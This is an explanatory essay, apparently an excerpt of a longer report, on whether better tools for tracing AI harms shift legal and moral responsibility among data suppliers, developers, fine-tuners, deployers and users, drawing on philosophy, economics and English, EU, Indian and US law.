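# Would Better Tools for Tracing AI Harms Change Who Is Held Responsible?

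## What is traced after an AI harm, and what being held responsible means

Attribution, in the study of AI harms, means finding out what or who caused something that an AI system did. Engineers do it to repair faults. Injured people, regulators and courts do it to make someone pay, stop or admit a mistake. An attribution tool is any method or record that helps with this, from a server log to a technique for probing a neural network's internals. These tools are improving, but it is less clear whether better tracing would put responsibility on the people who could have prevented a harm or just move the blame to whoever is easiest to trace.

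*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,001 AI incidents in three public databases covering January 2016 to early September 2026. An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. The incidents range from a chatbot message telling a student to die to changes in a search algorithm that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent.

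### The parties to an AI system

In a hypothetical case, Ana, who has always repaid her debts, applies to a bank for a loan. A loan officer pastes her file into an AI assistant and asks for a recommendation. The assistant recommends refusing the loan, the officer accepts the recommendation, and the bank sends Ana a rejection letter.

Five parties contributed to that letter. A data supplier sold records of past loans in which a clerical error marks some people who repaid early as defaulters. A developer built and trained a general-purpose language model. A fine-tuner, usually a smaller company, trained that model further on the supplier's records to turn it into a loan assistant. The bank, as the deployer, put the assistant into service, set the cutoff score for refusals, and decided that officers need not double-check them. The loan officer, not Ana, is the user, meaning the person who gave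 the system its task.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same chain and points out that users know best what they will do with the system but may not know about limitations that others found earlier in the chain. No single party fully understands how the whole system works. Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, also found that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that let other industries isolate a failure and correct it.

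The legal categories don't match these roles exactly either. Under the EU AI Act, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as its "provider", roughly the Act's word for developer, so Ana's fine-tuner could inherit the developer's duties. In *AI and Consumer Rights in India Working Paper*, Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) ask almost the same question as Ana, whether the bank, the model's builder or the data supplier should be responsible when a system rejects a loan because of biased training data. India's Consumer Protection Act recognises manufacturers, sellers and service providers. Kumar and colleagues think data suppliers and developers could both count as manufacturers, the fine-tuner as a seller or service provider, and the bank as a service provider. The Indian Act seems to cover all of them, without any rule for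 dividing liability among them.

### Four tools and their questions

Causal tracing tests which parts of a model's internal computation an output depends on by changing or restoring them. An investigator might find a few components that turn Ana's refusal into an approval when altered. That would show where the components are in the model, but someone would still have to find out how they came to work that way.

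Data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to an output. In Ana's case, it could identify the mislabelled early repayers. Stage attribution estimates the effect of a whole phase of training, which could help to separate the fine-tuner's work from the developer's. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a stage's effect as γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ′), where x is the input (Ana's file), θ is the actual model, θ′ is the model as it would have been without that stage's updates, and γ is a measure of behaviour, such as the probability the model gives to a certain answer. Nobody can observe θ′ without retraining, so the method estimates it.

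A provenance record is a log, signature or watermark showing which system, version or account produced something. At a bank, this may be just a login name and a version number. For AI agents on the internet, *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how people harmed by an agent often have no way to link its behaviour to the operator controlling it. It proposes planting "canaries", distinctive markers that let the company hosting the model find the session and account.

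Incident forensics reconstructs what a system did and why, rigorously enough to withstand challenge. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar machines, lists what an event record should connect: the identity of the system and model, what it perceived, its decisions and actions, the safety settings, any human intervention, and its update and maintenance history. For Ana, the useful entries might show that the bank raised a refusal threshold in March and dropped a review step in April.

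Each tool can identify only the kind of cause it is designed to find. Data attribution returns training examples, and however precise it becomes, it will never return the bank's decision to drop the review step. So the choice of tool, or which one happens to be available, makes some possible causes more likely to be identified than others before the tracing begins.

### Why design choices are hard to pin down

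In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that it is uncertain whether existing liability rules can deal adequately with harms from general-purpose AI. They write that harms can be difficult to trace to specific design choices, especially since companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, and that model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. Agents that work with little human oversight make these problems worse.

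Part of the difficulty is scientific. A large model spreads information across many of its billions or trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output, and the techniques for doing so rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Tracing is also difficult because developers usually limit what they reveal about training data.

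Better causal tracing would ease the scientific problem, but it would not open a closed dataset or change the number of parties involved. There may also be no single design choice to find. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the example of a health chatbot that answers a neutral question with dangerous medical misinformation. The causes include a decision about whether to answer, the model's tendency to make things up, and the choice to deploy it in a high-risk setting, but none of them can be reduced to a specific parameter or configuration decision.

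Bengio and colleagues also give the main reason to want better tools. When harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, companies have less incentive to spend money preventing them.

### Causing, being liable, being blamed

"Responsible" has several meanings. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating causal, legal, moral and role responsibility. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, quoted in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), expresses these meanings as questions, including which event caused another, who is or will be liable, and whose duty it was to do something. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish cause, liability and blame.

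Causing a harm is the easiest kind of responsibility to establish, but it settles the least. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The mislabelled records, the fine-tuning, the bank's threshold and the missing review were together enough to get Ana's loan refused. If removing any one of them would have got her the loan, each is a cause, and also what lawyers call a but-for cause, something without which the harm would not have happened, so the supplier, the fine-tuner and the bank all caused the refusal.

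Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to accept punishment for it, and it needs more than causation. In negligence law, a claimant must normally show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm of the kind the duty covers. If Ana's supplier had checked its records as carefully as anyone could reasonably ask, it would still be a cause of her refusal but would owe her nothing. Conversely, if the loan officer had carelessly typed in the wrong income, the bank might have to pay for its employee's mistake, which lawyers call vicarious liability. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be responsible in this way without having contributed to the cause at all. Compensation can also be paid without any finding on cause. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* reports that about 60 per cent of awards from a vaccine-injury fund come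 through settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

Blame is the judgement that someone acted wrongly, whether or not the act was unlawful. Porter and colleagues consider it fair only if the person could in practice have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. Ana may well blame the loan officer, whose name is on the letter, but the officer never saw the training records and had no power over the threshold.

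Between March 17 and April 8, 2022, a code change on a server at the US credit agency Equifax lowered the scores of roughly 76,000 New Yorkers, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. Some of them may have been denied credit or given worse terms as a result, according to Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025). Any refusal would have come from a lender, but the fault was at Equifax, so Equifax was held liable. It paid New York $725,000 and covered the cost of putting things right for the lenders' customers, as News10NBC's *New York AG settles with Equifax over credit score errors* reported. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, also found in its *Consent Order* (2025) that a coding error had sent lenders inaccurate scores and that Equifax lacked reasonable procedures to assure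 accuracy. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

In another case the lender itself paid. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that Earnest, a student loan company, had settled allegations about its AI underwriting models. The office alleged that Earnest had never tested the models for unequal effects, had trained them on arbitrary human decisions, and had used the average default rate at an applicant's college as a variable, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. In the settlement agreement, Earnest denied the allegations. They concern choices the lender made, and proving them would not have required tracing any single refusal through the model.

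A CFPB rule then removed "disparate impact" from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Disparate impact is the theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it falls harder on one group. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that state laws and other federal statutes did not change. An investigator could therefore trace the same unequal refusals to the same variable with equal certainty in June and in August, but the federal credit rule would support a claim only in June.

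### Shift or relocation

Suppose that at first nobody is held responsible for Ana's refusal. Then an investigator uses data attribution to find the mislabelled records, and a court makes the supplier, which could have caught the fault, compensate her. This is a shift of accountability, in which a party that could have prevented the harm now bears a cost or sanction it had previously escaped.

Suppose instead that the bank pulls its login records, which accurately show that the officer accepted the refusal four seconds after it appeared. The bank disciplines the officer but doesn't change the threshold or add the missing review. This is a relocation of blame, in which blame moves to another party without reaching the one best able to prevent the harm. Madeleine Elish calls someone in the officer's position a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system they barely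 controlled.

Three questions distinguish the two outcomes in any past case: whom people held responsible before the tool arrived, whom they held responsible afterwards, and whether that second party could have prevented the harm. The third is the hardest to answer. The party must have had the knowledge and the practical power to prevent the harm. But-for causation is not enough, since by that standard the officer could have prevented Ana's refusal simply by overriding it. Equifax clearly meets the stricter test because it made the code change itself. Other cases are open to argument. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tesla, facing a lawsuit over a crash that involved its automated driving system, published vehicle logs to suggest driver error. Such logs can be accurate and still not show whether the driver had a realistic chance to avoid the crash.

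### What evidence there is

No study appears to have measured whether better attribution tools change who is held responsible for AI harms. Such a study would have to follow similar harms, some investigated with these tools and some without, and record whether each led to a payment, a penalty or neither.

Xiao and colleagues used a language model, checked against human coders, to classify what happened after 1,060 incidents in a public repository. An investigation or a lawsuit followed 47 per cent of the incidents, but only 15 per cent led to any remedy, and 6 per cent to compensation. Regulators imposed penalties in 101 of the 114 incidents that led to any. Attempts to establish who was responsible were therefore much more common than remedies or penalties. The figures cannot show whether better tracing would narrow this gap, because the study did not compare good tracing with bad, and many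 of the lawsuits were still running.

Researchers therefore differ on how much better tracing would help. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that agents spread causation over so many parties that none is culpable enough to answer for a harm, and that continuous provenance records are the solution. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) also expects attribution to help, provided it reliably links an agent's action to a definite legal person. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that provenance can establish that AI took part in a piece of work, but institutions must still decide whether that was acceptable and who should respond when the work goes wrong. *No One to Blame* (2026) doubts the common assumption that better standards and auditing can overcome failures of accountability.

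The rest of the evidence is indirect. Philosophy and economics offer predictions, and legal rules determine what a claimant must prove and who must keep the records. Laboratory tests measure how accurate the tools are, but not their effect in court. Flight recorders, DNA evidence and the British Post Office's computer records allow before-and-after comparisons, though in fields other than AI. Controlled experiments show how recordings and explanations affect how people assign blame, while court cases and the incident reports of 2026 show who was held responsible for particular harms.

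The incident reports should be read with some care. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) lists selective reporting, missing technical detail and inconsistent attribution of causes as the usual weaknesses of incident databases. Companies seldom fill these gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of them.

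## What philosophy and economics predict

Better tracing can put responsibility where it belongs only if people now escape it because nobody knows what caused the harm. Philosophers have argued since at least 1980 over whether that ignorance is the main reason people escape responsibility, first for harms caused by governments and companies and later for those caused by machines that learn. Economists have asked more narrowly how much a company will spend on preventing harm when courts cannot tell whether the company caused it.

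### Many hands

Thompson (1980), a political theorist, named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in such different ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. Thompson thought that the usual responses, which blame either the people at the top or everyone collectively, distort what responsibility means. Thompson instead asks whether each person helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

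An attribution tool can help to establish the cause of a harm and defeat some pleas of ignorance, for example if a message log shows that an executive opened a warning. But Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, gives several reasons why responsibility can remain hard to assign even with good evidence. Even when investigators identify everyone who made a mistake, each mistake may look tiny beside the damage. Some people will also say that if they hadn't done it, someone else would have. In a large organisation this is often true, and then tracing cannot refute it. Thompson rejects the excuse because, if it cleared one person, it would also clear every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible.

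The hardest problem is that there may be nobody who both knew about a defect and had the power to fix it, though Thompson adds that people with that power usually should have known. Suppose an analyst at Ana's bank noticed in April that the loan assistant was refusing good borrowers but could not change the refusal threshold, and the executive who could change it never saw the figures. Perfect records would show what each of them knew and could control, but neither would have had both the knowledge and the control.

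Investigators may also know a great deal and still decline to blame anyone. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 interviewed hundreds of people, reviewed thousands of documents and published a 567-page report that did not pass judgement on any individual. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission.

Thompson proposes assigning particular people in advance to monitor an organisation's structure and make or recommend changes. They need enough independence to resist pressure and enough knowledge to anticipate problems. If the bank had appointed someone to oversee its lending software, the log entries for the raised threshold and the dropped review would lead to a person who should have known and could have acted.

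In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, however, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that it is premature to conclude that responsibility must fall short in principle when people act jointly. They attribute such conclusions mainly to the method used to reach them. If they are right, carefully analyzing who contributed what should leave fewer harms without a responsible individual.

In computing, though, better tracing may reveal more people who contributed to a harm, rather than fewer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that tracing a computer-related disaster usually leads in many directions, because a single error seldom explains it. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to computing and added three more barriers to accountability: developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and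 companies own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits these barriers for machine learning. Tracing should weaken the excuse about bugs, since it is harder to call an error unavoidable once someone has found the batch of data behind it and the test that would have caught it. Tracing would not make companies liable for the software they own, because that requires a change in the law or in contracts.

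### Machines that keep learning

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines produce harms for which nobody can justly be blamed. On this account, a person is responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can choose between alternatives based on those facts. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the results as long as the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

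Matthias gives two reasons why machine learning upsets this arrangement, and attribution tools affect them very differently. One is that neural networks are opaque, so their makers can only feed them test inputs and observe the outputs. They therefore don't know what causes a network's behavior, which causal tracing and data attribution are designed to help explain.

The other reason is that some machines keep learning while in use. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a considerable financial loss. The lift has changed its own settings since the manufacturer sold it, and because it learns by trial and error, errors are part of how it works. Even if a perfect tool later traced the long wait to a conference that had drawn the lifts to another floor the week before, nobody could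 have predicted that this lift would fail on that day.

Much depends on how specific the foresight has to be. The manufacturer could surely have known that some lifts would sometimes strand someone. Matthias replies that a statistic about lifts in general can't rule out an error by any one lift, so it doesn't settle who is responsible, though the manufacturer might be at fault for selling such lifts without a proper warning. For Thompson, executives need only have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By that standard, the manufacturer should have limited waiting times, and much of the responsibility gap closes. Thompson's standard seems better for mass-produced goods, since a maker of ordinary kettles can't predict which kettle will fail either.

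Ana's loan assistant finished its training before the bank installed it, so only the opacity argument applies to it. Tools could narrow the gap that opacity creates. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) warn that new technical or legal tools can't close responsibility gaps by themselves. They recommend designing the whole system, including the people in it, for "meaningful human control".

### The nearest human

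Matthias worries that nobody can fairly take the blame, but Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, expects that somebody will take it anyway, usually the nearest human operator. Elish calls this operator a moral crumple zone because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact and protects the driver.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that the emergency system had started, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full and misled them. A second-by-second log of every switch they touched would have proved that they turned off the pumps, but investigators would also have needed a log of the instrument readings to see why that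 seemed sensible.

This is how a more detailed record of human actions can make things worse. The designers and managers who narrowed the operators' options did so months earlier and elsewhere, so a log of the control room doesn't include them. Adding detail to that log produces more evidence against the operators and none against anyone else. Ana's loan officer is in the same position. Adding eye-tracking data to the bank's login record might prove that the officer never read the file, but it would reveal nothing about the threshold.

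Something close to this happened after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Within days, television stations replayed video of the safety driver glancing down just before the crash, and the coverage began to treat the driver as the cause. Two months later the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, published a preliminary report on the software. The system had failed to recognise the victim as a pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. When Elish wrote, the driver was still the one facing a possible manslaughter charge.

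Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer was blamed, not the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software. The cases also differ in that the Therac-25's technicians had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong. Still, the contrast suggests that a record of what the machine did protects operators best if it comes out before the public has decided whom to blame.

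The record also has to contain the right information. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, although decades of research have found that people handle sudden handovers badly. A log of whether the autopilot met its specification would therefore show no malfunction. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, investigators who had the flight recorders listed the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training among the causes, but American headlines still focused on the pilots.

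### When every cause is known

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure how thinly responsibility can spread even when nobody is ignorant of anything. Their definition assumes complete knowledge of the facts and of how causes produce effects. If a party's act was a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make that act decisive. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0.

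If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result by switching sides. If five of the others had switched, the count would be 6–5 and that voter would be decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every majority voter is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. In a 1,001–0 win, the degree falls to 1/501.

The voting example also works with data suppliers. If eleven suppliers each sold the fine-tuner a bad batch of loan records, and any six bad batches would have been enough to make the assistant refuse Ana, a flawless data attribution tool would list all eleven, and each would have a degree of responsibility of 1/6. More tracing cannot raise that figure, because it depends on how the harm came about, not on how much anyone knows about it. In Ana's original story, each fault was a but-for cause, so the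 supplier, the fine-tuner and the bank each have a degree of 1.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that these degrees do not behave like probabilities. The eleven voters' degrees add up to almost 2, and those of the six majority voters add up to 6, so a court could not simply use them as shares of the damages. Chockler and Halpern themselves suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. But Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

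Some people deny that sharing an act reduces each person's responsibility. The essay *who is responsible* sets out the position that if a million people knowingly act together to kill someone, each by dropping one grain of sand, each is fully guilty of murder. That position fits conspirators better than suppliers who have never heard of one another. American tort law sometimes reaches a similar result without a conspiracy. Chockler and Halpern note that a defendant's responsibility does not normally shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury.

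Their scheme defines blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party could have expected to bear, given what it knew before it acted. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. That marksman's degree of responsibility for the death is 1 and everyone else's is 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A ballistics test could identify who fired the live bullets, but it would be no reason to blame that marksman more than the others.

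Sometimes the better standard for blame is what a party should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a well-documented side effect that the doctor had never heard of. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if judged by what the doctor believed, but high if judged by what a competent doctor would have checked. Attribution tools could produce a real shift in responsibility by changing what a party should have known. If data attribution became so cheap that any careful fine-tuner would run it before release, a fine-tuner that skipped it could no longer plead ignorance of the bad records.

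### What a company has to lose

Shavell (1985), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, modelled how uncertainty about the cause of a harm affects prevention, as with a lung cancer that might have come from smoking, X-rays or a chemical plant. If courts make a party pay only when the probability that it caused the harm passes some threshold, such as 50 per cent, a party whose probability is always below the threshold may have too little reason to take care.

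Suppose a lending system wrongly refuses 100 people a year, costing each of them $10,000, and whoever caused a refusal owes the applicant that money. The developer's training caused 40 of the refusals and the bank's settings caused 60, but nobody can tell which are which. In each case the probability that the developer was the cause is 40 per cent, so a court that holds liable whoever more likely than not caused the refusal will always find against the bank.

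| Rule | Developer pays | Bank pays |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not, without a tool | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| In proportion to probability, without a tool | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| More likely than not, with a tool that identifies each cause | $400,000 | $600,000 |

Now suppose that the developer could prevent half of its 40 harms with a test costing $150,000. The test is worth running because it would save applicants $200,000. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, the developer gains nothing from the test without the tool. With the tool, the test cuts the developer's bill from $400,000 to $200,000, saving more than it costs, so the tool shifts accountability. Proportional liability would give the developer the same incentive without case-by-case tracing, as long as the court had a good estimate of the developer's overall share and revised it when the share fell.

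Under a threshold rule, the tool has to be accurate enough to bring the probability over the threshold. Suppose it attributes 40 of the refusals to the developer. If it is right about 32 of them, the probability in each case is 80 per cent and the developer pays for all 40. If it is right about only 18, the probability is 45 per cent and the developer pays nothing, even though the court has better evidence than it had before.

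Even a perfect tracing tool would sometimes not change who has to compensate the injured person. A seller that must compensate every injured customer, regardless of which supplier caused the defect, pays the same amount with or without the tool. So does an employer who is vicariously liable for a mistake, whichever employee made it. Tracing might still help the seller or employer fix the fault, or recover money from a supplier whose contract allows it.

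The tool may also identify someone who can't pay in full. Shavell's survey of accident liability calls this the judgment-proof problem. The developer in the example could instead be a small fine-tuner with $50,000 in assets. Without the tool, the bank compensates all 100 applicants in full. With it, 40 of them can claim only against the fine-tuner, and they get $1,250 each. The fine-tuner won't pay $150,000 for the test when it has at most $50,000 to lose, so more accurate tracing leaves 40 people worse off without preventing any harm. In some cases where two parties caused the same injury, American courts can avoid this outcome by letting the victim collect the full amount from whichever of them can pay.

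The legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider raises a deeper doubt about assigning liability by cause. He argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, and that may not be the party a tool identifies. In the earlier example of a developer that can pay, suppose the developer could prevent its 40 harms only by retraining the model for $600,000, while the bank could catch all 40 by restoring its human review for $60,000. Without the tool, the bank pays for those harms, so it has a strong reason to restore the review. With the tool, the developer owes $400,000 a year instead. If the benefit of retraining would last only a year, the developer would spend less by paying the applicants than by retraining, and the harms would continue.

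The developer could pay the bank to restore the review, and both would gain. But the two companies would have to agree on a deal and enforce it, which gets harder as more companies join the chain. Someone would also have to look beyond the model and notice the missing review, which was a but-for cause of the same 40 refusals.

### Conditions for a shift

The theories can lead to different predictions about the same case. If proof of a software fault emerges two months after a damning video, it may be early enough for a lawsuit, which is what matters in Shavell's model, but too late to change whom the public blames, which is Elish's concern.

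| Theory | Better tracing shifts accountability if | It relocates blame or changes nothing if |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | one person or body had both the knowledge and the power to fix the fault | knowledge and power lay with different people |
| Responsibility gap | the only obstacle was that nobody could see inside the system | the system kept learning in use, and general foresight of errors does not count |
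| Moral crumple zone | the record covers the machine and what it showed the operator, and comes out early | the record mainly covers what the operator did |
| Degree of responsibility | each cause was necessary for the harm | there were many causes and the harm needed only some of them |
| Shavell's model | the tool lifts a party that can pay above the court's threshold | the evidence stays below the threshold, the same party pays anyway, or the identified party has no money |
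| Cheapest cost avoider | the party the tool identifies could also have prevented the harm most cheaply | another party could have prevented it for less, and the two cannot strike a deal |

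## What the law requires to be proved, and who must keep the records

Whether better tracing changes who pays depends on what the claimant has to prove. Some rules require the claimant to link the harm to one party's mistake, so evidence from a tracing tool can decide the case. Under other rules, the same party pays no matter who made the mistake, and the tool matters only afterwards, when companies argue over who should reimburse whom.

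Ana's refusal is an awkward example here because she lost only money. Outside contract law, many legal systems compensate purely financial losses only in limited circumstances. Suppose instead that Ben asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether he can safely combine two medicines. It tells him he can, and he ends up in hospital. One company developed the underlying model, another fine-tuned it for medical questions, and the pharmacy put it on its website.

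### Five rules and what each requires

Contract law starts from what the parties promised each other. If the fine-tuner promised the pharmacy that 99 per cent of answers would be correct and only 90 per cent are, the pharmacy can prove the breach by counting the wrong answers. It must still show that the breach caused its loss, but it doesn't need to know why the model makes mistakes.

Negligence is harder to prove, because Ben has to show that a particular company's carelessness caused his injury. If data attribution traced the chatbot's answer to out-of-date drug leaflets that the fine-tuner never checked, that could be evidence of both carelessness and causation, and Ben could win a case he would otherwise lose.

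Under strict product liability, Ben has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that anyone was careless. A medical chatbot that approves a dangerous combination is less safe than people can reasonably expect, whichever stage of training caused the error.

A party with a non-delegable duty can hire someone else to do the work but is still legally responsible for it. Such duties are rare in English law, though *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) says they may arise in prisons, care homes and schools. Hospitals owe one to their patients. A hospital that had used the chatbot to check Ben's prescriptions would probably have to compensate him even if only the developer had been careless.

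Pooled rules require the least proof of who caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimant developed cancer years after her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not identify which one made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

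Market-share liability resembles the proportional liability in Shavell's model. It made sense for the drug DES because its manufacturers used the same formula, so a company's market share was a fair estimate of its share of the harm. AI models differ in how often they fail, so market share is a worse guide. The rule might suit a defamatory image that any of several models could have produced, but a reliable watermark would identify the source and make the estimate unnecessary.

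| Rule | What the claimant must prove | Would a better account of the cause change who pays? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A broken promise that caused a loss | Sometimes, if the promise concerns the source of the fault |
| Negligence | Carelessness by a particular party that caused the harm | Often |
| Strict product liability | A defect that caused the harm | Less often for the victim, but often between companies |
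| Non-delegable duty | Harm from a failure in work that the party must answer for | Seldom for the victim, but it helps the payer recover money |
| Market-share liability | Harm from this type of product, and defendants with a substantial market share | Yes, because a company that can rule itself out pays nothing |

### How English courts might decide

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry specialists, published a legal statement on unintended AI harms. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), the statement concludes that English courts can already deal with these harms through contract, negligence and product liability law. The statement is a forecast by experienced barristers and does not bind any court. According to a passage quoted in the Law Gazette, nobody appears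 to have applied negligence law to an AI failure so far.

An AI system has no legal personality in English law, so Ben cannot sue the chatbot. A company also cannot be vicariously liable for what the chatbot does, because vicarious liability requires a legal person who did something wrong. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains.

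A California statute, AB 316, has ruled out a related defence since January 2026. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault, so the pharmacy could use the chat log to argue that Ben was to blame.

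The Taskforce accepts that AI's opacity can make causation hard to prove, but considers the problem "neither more severe nor different in kind" than problems in other fields. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes one solution the Taskforce has in mind: experts examine the prompts and try different scenarios to see how the output changes. This could work well for Ben, because if the chatbot approves the same combination in 300 out of 1,000 tests, experts can show that the chatbot is dangerous without looking inside the network. But they would need the version that answered Ben, with the same settings, and the companies may have replaced it by the time he sues. The tests also wouldn't show whether the developer or the fine-tuner introduced the fault.

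When but-for causation is impossible to prove, courts could turn to two existing exceptions. The first comes from *Fairchild*, a case about a cancer caused by asbestos, in which scientists could not tell which of several exposures had made the claimant ill. The House of Lords held that it was enough for a defendant's breach of duty to have materially increased the risk. The second, "material contribution to damage", applies when several careless parties each contributed to a single harm but no one contribution was necessary for it. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply this exception to AI.

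Bishop and Richards-Gaskin retell its example of two waste plants, one of which uses an AI system. Both negligently discharge equal amounts into a river, and together they push the pollution over a threshold. If neither discharge was enough alone, each plant already looks like a but-for cause. The exception matters more if there are three plants and any two would have been enough, because removing any one would change nothing. In a case like that of the eleven data suppliers, data attribution could help the claimant prove that each supplier contributed.

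Developers of general-purpose models would often not be liable for harm even if their model was proved to have contributed to it. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, who served in the expert group behind the statement, summarises its conclusions. A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. Developers of general-purpose models usually aren't liable for uses that they could not foresee or that others failed to test properly.

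Injured users' own carelessness can also reduce their compensation. Pinsent Masons quotes the statement's examples of a user who ignores a system's warnings or fails to intervene when errors first appear, and a chat log could prove either. Some users could partly become the crumple zones that Elish describes, though the defence never removes all liability. Mills & Reeve adds that courts are less likely to find non-commercial users negligent.

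England's strict liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, would probably not help Ben either. It covers AI inside a physical product such as a robot, but probably not pure software, and the Law Commission plans to review this gap. Ben would have a better claim if he were a patient harmed by a National Health Service (NHS) trust's faulty diagnostic tool. The trust could not escape liability by blaming the developer, but it could seek a contribution from the developer afterwards, and better tracing would be valuable at that stage.

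New tools can also raise the legal standard of care. The Taskforce's examples of possible negligence include a radiologist who fails to use an affordable AI system that is highly effective at finding tumours. Affordable data attribution could similarly change what a fine-tuner should have known.

### When the missing record is the company's problem

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier to win a strict liability claim without fully explaining what caused the harm. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Software counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and provided outside any commercial activity. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used for professional purposes.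 Ben, but not Ana, could claim under it.

The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in 2015 that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty, according to Mondaq's *Defective by design*.

Ben must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link. But if a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and a letter from the hospital make his claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose its relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over a million lines of raw log may not be enough.

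If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. Once the court accepts a defect, it also presumes that the defect caused the injury if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with it. The company can rebut either presumption, but must produce the evidence to do so.

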